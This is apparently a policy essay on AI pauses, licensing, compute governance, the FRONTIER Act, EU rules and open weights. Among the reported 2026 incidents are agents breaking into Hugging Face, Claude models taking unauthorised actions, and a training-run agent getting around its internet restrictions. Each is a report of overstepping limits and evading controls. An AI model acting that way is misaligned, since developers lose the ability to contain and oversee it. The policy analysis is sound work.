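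The sponsors have already changed how they describe superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording was better suited to catching a model that becomes dangerous through fine-tuning, but it would also have covered many more ordinary products.

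The Los Angeles Times reported that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". President Trump rejects the idea altogether. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

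### What the extra time is for

The case for pausing is that AI development currently outpaces safety research, security work and legislation, which all take time. There is already a backlog. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considered this number typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

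The value of a month of pause depends on when it comes. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on, which favours stopping late. But stopping late requires somebody to recognise that the next model would be dangerous, and a surgical pause also requires the leaders to know how far ahead they are. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On his figures, one leading company could stop for at most a few months before losing its lead, while all the American companies together could stop for up to a year.

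A pause also needs a condition for ending. The Sanders–Casar pause depends on the new department's safety rules, and the sponsors' summaries give no deadline for them. An administration could extend the pause by working slowly on the rules or end it early by writing weak ones quickly.

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely. Only the first no longer applies if everyone else pauses too. This is why the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, the disagreement is about enforcement; if not, it is about how dangerous the technology is, which no verification system could settle.

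### Leakage and trust between two developers

The more common objection is that a pause would give the lead to any developer that kept going, which is leakage from one developer to another. Fortune (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks making a similar argument against AI regulation in general, on the grounds that China "will not adopt the same constraints".

A simple game shows why the objection is strong. Developers A and B each choose whether to pause or race. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff first, and higher is better. The values are only illustrative.

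| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Talking doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to pause.

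Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 4. Perhaps customers would punish a company that broke the agreement, or its managers have come to believe that an unchecked race could end in losing control of their own model. A now prefers to pause if B pauses, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing gives A an expected payoff of 3p, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so A should pause if p is greater than one half.

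In this second game, both developers pause if they trust each other enough, and many statements by company leaders fit it well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused, according to findings in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic backed a pause on the condition that several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. The company argued that one firm slowing down alone would do little to reduce the risk, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*.

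These statements are easy to make, and a company in the first game could make them too. The condition also becomes harder to meet with more participants. If pausing benefits A only when all four rivals stop, and they decide independently, A must believe each is about 84 percent likely to stop for the chance that all four stop to reach 50 percent.

A law can remove the need for trust by imposing an expected penalty on racing, equal to the chance of detection times the size of the penalty. If this is subtracted from every racer's payoff in the first table, any expected penalty above 1 brings the 4 below 3 and the 1 below 0, so both developers pause whatever they expect of each other. The Sanders–Casar bill would address both detection and penalties. Scripps News reports that regulators would get full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, and that violators could have to surrender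 their technology for destruction. But the United States cannot impose such penalties on a developer in China.

Supporters of a pause have several replies to the China problem. thezvi argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the US has other ways to restrain China, including chip controls. Chinese developers also learn partly from the outputs of American models, so a halt at the frontier would probably slow them somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. The US and China could also agree to stop together. They established a hotline for reporting AI incidents after their September summit, which may build some trust, but neither side can use it to check what the other is training.

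### Stored-up compute

Another objection applies even if everyone complies. A halt on training doesn't stop factories from making chips, so developers have more hardware when it ends than when it began. Astral Codex Ten calls this a compute overhang.

Suppose the largest training run a developer could carry out grows fivefold each year. After a six-month halt, the next run could be about 2.2 times (5^0.5) as large as one at the start of the halt. With fourfold growth, the rate Ansari cites for frontier models, the next run would be twice as large. Better algorithms add to the jump if researchers keep finding them during the halt. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, six months of progress would multiply the effective size by another 1.7, for a total of about 3.7 times with fivefold growth.

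The first training run after a halt would be no larger than what developers could have trained on the same date without one. But developers would have skipped the smaller models in between, so people would face the whole increase at once instead of having a chance to find and correct problems at each step.

This argument fails to the extent that chip production is also limited. If a cap held the growth of the largest feasible run to 1.5-fold a year, it would grow by only 22 percent in six months. If no new chips arrived, only better algorithms would drive growth. Sanders's draft bill, which proposes a moratorium on data centres, would address this part of the problem. Even without a cap, a long halt might reduce chip orders, because developers expect revenue from new models to help pay for the hardware. A six-month halt probably wouldn't change much, since factories would still be filling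 earlier orders.

Regulators could also end the halt gradually. They might first allow runs 50 percent larger than before, spend three months examining the resulting models, and then allow another 50 percent increase. Developers would reach the same 2.2-fold increase, but with a chance to learn from an intermediate model. However, regulators would have to keep enforcing a ceiling after the pause had officially ended, when developers would have large amounts of idle hardware and a strong incentive to use it.

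### How the "pause button" would work

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues tried to work out what an enforceable international halt would require. They call their proposed system a Compute Pause Button and don't claim that the political will for it exists. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause.

The proposed pause begins with a threshold on training compute, chosen because regulators can count compute before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The paper cites 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster as figures from regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at full capacity, so a cap on cluster size would be of little use without a limit on total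 operations. An expert panel would lower the threshold whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less compute.

The system would then act at three points. Technical controls would limit what chips can do, tracing would follow chips and customers through the supply chain, and regulation would determine who may make, buy or export the hardware. At each point somebody has to set the rules, make people follow them and check whether they did, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call governance, enforcement and verification. They compare these functions to a tax system, in which a legislature sets the rates, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors later look for evasion.

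Chips with a limited operating licence show how the parts fit together:

1. An international or national authority decides how many operations each chip may perform and issues a licence for that amount.
2. The chip counts its operations and shuts down, or slows severely, when it has used them up.
3. The owner applies for a new licence, and the authority checks who holds the chip and where it is.
4. To begin a pause, the authority stops renewing licences.

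The chip needs no internet connection for this, since an official could deliver the licence by hand. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a version in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, could be ready within a year, but a skilled owner might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence. The more secure hardware versions need years of research, as do the other on-chip mechanisms in Ansari's ratings. Refusing every renewal would also shut down hospital software along with frontier training. The authority would need some way to tell the two apart, because a simple count of operations doesn't show what the operations were for.

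A cap on chip production would address stored-up compute. Chip-producing countries would agree on quotas and license their manufacturers. Each manufacturer would log every batch of silicon wafers, and inspectors would compare the logs with factory output and shipping records. The US Drug Enforcement Administration similarly sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs. Because few countries make advanced chips, the agreement could start with a few members, but it would not cover Chinese factories unless China joined.

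Some of the other mechanisms are becoming less effective. One proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could link enough of them for a frontier training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that Google DeepMind researchers have since trained models over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity. Developers could also split a large run into small jobs that each stay within the limit.

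The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues still consider the treaty the most successful model available, which seems fair, since it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. Whether slowing is enough for AI depends on how much damage a single violator could do, and a finished model is far easier to copy than an enrichment plant.

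### What companies paused in 2026

A ceiling on training compute would probably have missed much of what led companies to pause in 2026, because the problems appeared when they used and tested models internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

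Meanwhile, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to delay developing or releasing models that could pose catastrophic risks. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, relaying Axios, reports that Anthropic would hold back such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company with a large lead can wait and still stay ahead. The new promise lapses when a rival catches up, which is when the company has the strongest reason to cut corners. But the old promise might have required Anthropic to play the losing move in the first game, pausing while others raced, and probably no company would do this for long.

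After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company says it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on certain tasks, including those that let a model execute code. A further reason for caution came on 7 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself.

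OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The largest planned run was still on hold at that point. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, according to the company, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

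OpenAI chose the scope of the pause, decided when its safeguards were good enough and supplied the public account of both. But some of the changes were meant to last. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. OpenAI has also accepted extra ongoing monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

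Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not initially pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of August, after Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic had announced its own pause. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that for several weeks it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

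It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Neither company stopped training altogether. Fortune notes that some people in the industry credited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter for these pauses, but both companies had just had serious incidents, which could explain the pauses on their own.

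OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted the company as pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. That description didn't cover less capable models. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure or end date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. The release shows that competition continued, but not that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, because a release so soon afterwards must have been planned beforehand.

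Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

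Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A partial check is that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would expose it to legal penalties. A delay therefore probably took place, as the commentary accepts, but the disclosure does little to show whether six weeks was enough.

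It is also unclear whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leads last a few months. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Shortly before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay therefore gives up more progress than it would have a year earlier, but faster progress also leaves safety researchers less time to prepare for each new level of capability.

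The 14-day wait, which Anthropic announced at the same time, is aimed at internal deployment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the new model for alignment and security work, and older models for any research. Someone therefore has to decide whether a project counts as safety work, which is often a matter of judgement because a better method for finding a model's errors may make its successor both safer and more capable.

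Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's records might be able to check such decisions. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators, but thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Amodei also wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

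OpenAI announced no matching delay in its essay of 30 November. It complained that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the problem of trust in the second game. To help establish a shared measure of progress, it promised to publish its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders cannot verify these figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. The proposal also doesn't name anyone to check that developers respect its limits, or specify what would happen to a developer that broke them.

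## What does licensing catch, and what does it miss?

Licensing would add the outside check that OpenAI's proposal lacks, because a company could not begin a licensed activity until an authority approved it. Unlike a pause, licensing lets approved work continue. How much it catches depends largely on which activities require a license.

### Five things a government could license

| What needs a licence | What the regulator must define | What it must measure | What it must be able to refuse | What it tends to miss |
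|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which companies count, and what makes one fit to build frontier models | Security, staff, procedures, ownership | The right to operate at all | Companies too small or too foreign to need a licence |
| Training run | A size of run, usually in operations | Compute, before and during the run | A run for which the company already has the chips | Abilities gained with less compute, or after training |
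| Release | What counts as a release, and which test results are unacceptable | The finished model's abilities and safeguards | A product that is ready to sell | Internal deployment |
| Use | The use, such as medical diagnosis | Performance in that use | A product or a customer | Uses that nobody declares |
| Auditor | Competence and independence | The quality of the auditor's work | The right to practise | Developers with no duty to hire an auditor |

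The evidence a regulator has depends on when the licence is required. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the regulator has to go by the planned compute and the company's general competence. Before a release it can test the model, but the company may have been using that model internally for months. A licence for the developer as a whole covers both stages, but a company that passed an inspection last year may train something quite different this year.

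Officials also find it harder to refuse a license as the developer spends more, because blocking a finished model may make a billion-dollar investment worthless, while blocking a planned training run causes some delay.

Licences for particular uses have the clearest standards, but they are a poor fit for a general-purpose chatbot because its users decide what to use it for. Some proposals, such as the Sanders–Casar bill, combine several kinds of licence.

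### Why ask for permission first?

Most products reach the market without anyone's approval, and courts deal with the harm afterwards. This works badly when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Liability also works badly when the company could not pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $100 million, it would prevent expected harm worth ten times its price, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. A licence could require the safeguard as a condition of release.

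But a licence also delays models that would have done no harm. In this example, 99 out of 100 releases would have gone well, and the regulator would have to justify the delay using a probability that nobody can measure precisely.

### Could a regulator do the job?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, who are legal scholars and computer scientists, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible. Their doubts about licensing concern expertise, standards, capture by industry and market concentration.

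A licensing agency needs people who understand frontier models, and the companies it regulates can pay them far more. One reply is that the US government already has some of this expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has screening agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that CAISI's tests have not noticeably slowed releases. But the tests have been for information only, so CAISI has not had to refuse a model based on a test and then defend the refusal in court, which would require stronger evidence.

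The lack of agreed standards is probably a more serious problem. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who didn't, but no accepted test shows that a model is safe to release. Supporters of licensing can reply that the agency should examine procedures instead, such as how a company protects its weights and who can stop a launch. Procedures are easier to check, but a company could follow all of them and still build a dangerous model.

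Capture means an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk is high in licensing frontier AI because there are few applicants, and they hold most of the information. Companies are already helping to write the rules. In October 2026 Anthropic was privately offering lawmakers a draft bill on frontier AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. This doesn't prove capture, since a company may lobby for rules it thinks are right. Competing private auditors could reduce an agency's dependence on the industry, but only if developers can't hire the most lenient one.

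A licence costs a newcomer proportionally more than an established company, so it can protect market leaders from competition. The usual response is to exempt small developers. Few companies develop frontier models already, and one that spends billions on training can afford an audit. However, every exemption also makes it easier for a small company with a dangerous model to avoid licensing, and this problem grows as training becomes more efficient.

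### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925, sorts developers into tiers by compute, revenue and spending. It counts affiliated companies together and looks back over 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier before it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially changed model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
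| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A published safety framework that the company must follow; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

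A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both financial tests. If a laboratory spent $12 billion over three years to build a powerful model, used it only for its own research and had no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. This is an odd result for a bill that otherwise addresses internal deployment more than the AI Kill Switch Act does.

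The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are the main reason a threshold meant to catch dangerous capabilities would need to be lowered.

### Which parts are licensing?

Only the verification organisations need a licence in the ordinary sense. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the organisation's methods become obsolete.

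The registration rule creates a register of large developers rather than a licensing system. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file, and the penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds to reject a developer as unsafe.

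The reports, internal risk summaries and incident notices are forms of disclosure. The safety framework goes somewhat further because the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and government regulations would set minimum requirements for the contents. None of these duties requires the developer to wait for permission.

The bill also provides for two kinds of outside examination. The yearly audit of a large developer asks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The verification organisation has to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. This happens in several steps:

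1. The developer gives the organisation access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report with recommended fixes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them.
4. Within another seven days, the organisation gives its opinion on whether this is enough.
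5. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

An auditor's unfavourable opinion does not stop a release. The bill penalises developers for failing to hire an auditor, withholding access or misleading the government, but it leaves the rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory to later regulations. Until then, a developer could disclose that its auditor found its safeguards inadequate and still launch the model as long as the danger was not imminent, though publicity might deter it.

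The standard is also very open, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several cancers could use this to justify a considerable chance of disaster, and two honest auditors could easily disagree. Guha and colleagues' objection about standards therefore still applies. The bill passes the problem to private organisations, but a government official must then decide whether their methods are adequate, which requires much of the expertise that outsourcing was supposed to make unnecessary.

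The organisations would have good reason to report problems. They could lose their licences if models they verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless they had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. That exception might also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of. Injured people could sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be their main incentive to verify models carefully.

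The system could also fail if an administration licensed no organisations. The largest developers' duty to hire an organisation begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on clients, so the duty would never take effect.

### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of the listed ways, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

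Licensing requires a developer to get approval before putting a model on the market. If the government relies on emergency orders instead, the developer may proceed until the government makes a case for stopping it, so the government has to notice the danger in time.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to about six weeks, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it.

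The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million a day. A company that only just qualified for the top tier would spend an average of about $9 million a day on AI development, so the penalty would more than double its costs. The usual maximum for breaking the disclosure and verification rules is $1 million a day, about a ninth of that company's spending, which a company might pay if it expected a new model to be very profitable.

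CNA reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast. The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as introduced, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred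 to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

### Four companies under the bill

Imagine four companies. A large American laboratory with tens of billions of dollars in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. A small firm distils that model into its own, using 10^24 operations. A foreign developer with $500 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights on an American website. A software company downloads those weights and fine-tunes them with 10^22 operations to make a customer-service product.

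| Company | Status under the bill | Duties | Could an emergency order stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American laboratory | Very large frontier developer | All of them | Yes, including internal use |
| Small firm that distils | Not a frontier developer | None | Only if it knowingly acted together with a company under an order |
| Foreign developer | Large frontier developer, if it does business with the US | Framework, yearly audit, registration, reports | Yes on paper, but enforcement abroad would be difficult |
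| Company that fine-tunes | Unclear | Possibly a public report and incident notices | Unclear |

The bill was written for companies like the large laboratory, which would have to report a loss of control over its model even before release. The definition has no exception for tests, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would probably count as an incident under this bill, though not under the AI Kill Switch Act.

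The small firm escapes because the bill counts the compute used to train a model and to modify it later, but not the compute used to train the teacher of a distilled model. An order under the emergency section also covers models trained in substantial part on the outputs of the model it names, but only if they were developed after the order. The order binds only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know of the order and act in concert with them, so it probably would not bind an independent firm that distilled the model through an ordinary customer account.

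Publishing the weights counts as deployment by the foreign developer, because the bill's definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. Collecting a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States would be difficult. An American host that kept distributing the weights after learning of an emergency order might be acting in concert with the developer, but the bill doesn't mention hosts, so a court would have to decide. The court's decision wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

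The software company's position depends on one ambiguous definition. A frontier developer is an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using the required compute, and this total includes the original run. On a literal reading, a company could become a frontier developer by taking a model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adding one twenty-thousandth of that amount. A court might instead conclude that the company has to do most of the training itself. The literal reading could require thousands of businesses to publish reports, while the narrower one would impose no duties on a company that removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning.

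### Limits on state law

The House bill grew out of a June discussion draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July version has no time limit but covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and enforce general laws such as those on fraud.

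The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California relies mainly on disclosure and does not require an outside audit, whereas Illinois does. How much an Illinois audit catches depends on whether the auditor judges a company's promises or only checks that the company kept them, as with the FRONTIER Act's two kinds of examination. Either way, the developer can keep working while it waits for the result.

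As introduced, the federal bill would override a state audit rule for more companies than it would itself audit. For this purpose, it defines "artificial intelligence developer" as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. The small firm in the example would have no federal duties, but apparently a state could not require it to disclose catastrophic risks either. The word "new" adds some doubt, because a state might argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new, although the sponsors' list of targets suggests they meant to include such laws.

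The bill is being revised, and its future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to the energy and science committees the same day. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

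If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that with a Republican president, the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain.

The revision would probably preserve the Illinois audit rule if that rule is stricter than the federal one. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For instance, a state might require more thorough audits but allow more time to report incidents, and it is unclear whether a court would compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

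Federal pressure can stop a state bill even without a federal statute. Utah's HB 286 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required large developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

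### Permission without a statute

Later in 2026 the same White House began deciding who could use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic wanted to give more companies access through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers could exploit it. thezvi reports that the White House refused, and that Anthropic complied although the legal basis was unclear. The European Union had been pressing for its major companies to have access.

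This was in effect a licence for a release, but it had no published criteria, required test or appeal. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation whom thezvi cites, saw little immediate harm in the decision but worried about the precedent. He argued that informal restrictions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal ones. thezvi agrees and adds that informal restrictions make planning difficult and invite corruption, but he thinks formal prior permission could be right for the most capable models. He says the government improvised because lawmakers had spent years refusing to prepare such a system.

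Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that President Trump then signed an executive order asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. Companies may decline, so the request isn't a licence, but declining is harder when the government has just shown that it will intervene and is also a major customer.

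The government went further in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. CNA attributes this only to "Washington", without naming the agency or giving the reason. It also reports that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the suspension was a safety decision or a continuation of that dispute. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish each final order, with redactions, and to send Congress every emergency order within three days.

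These episodes weaken one feasibility objection to licensing, because the government was able to refuse, and a leading developer obeyed, without a new agency or an agreed standard. They also support the objection about standards, because nobody can check whether the refusals prevented any harm. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit such improvised restrictions only if their purpose was to prevent an imminent catastrophe, so an official could still impose one by giving another reason, such as export control.

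### The European alternative

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These rules don't require a licence either. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or order the developer to withdraw it.

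The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. Its fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $900 million. At the FRONTIER Act's usual rate of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for almost two and a half years to cost as much.

The four companies would also fare somewhat differently. The small firm's model would fall below 10^25 operations, but the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The foreign developer would need a representative in the EU if it placed the model on the European market, and publishing the weights would not exempt it from the rules on systemic risk. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only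 if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the software company's 10^22 operations fall far short of that. This test is clearer than the American definition, but it misses modifications that remove safeguards using little compute.

The EU rules are weaker on internal deployment because they apply mainly to models that a provider places on the market. If a company used an unreleased model to build its successor, the rules would largely not apply. The FRONTIER Act would require companies with enough revenue to count as large to report regularly on the catastrophic risks of that use.

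## What do restrictions on open weights achieve?

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but that does little if thousands of people already have the weights. Governments have far more control over hosted models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it switched both models off worldwide for three weeks. If it had published the weights, people could have kept running their copies.

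### What publication changes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that has published a model's weights can never withdraw the model, control who uses it or improve its safeguards when people find weaknesses.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. It can publish an acceptable-use policy, but Chae, Kim and colleagues found such policies for only 21 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). About 61 percent had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for limits on use. Even a developer with an enforceable policy has few practical ways to find out that somebody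 has broken it.

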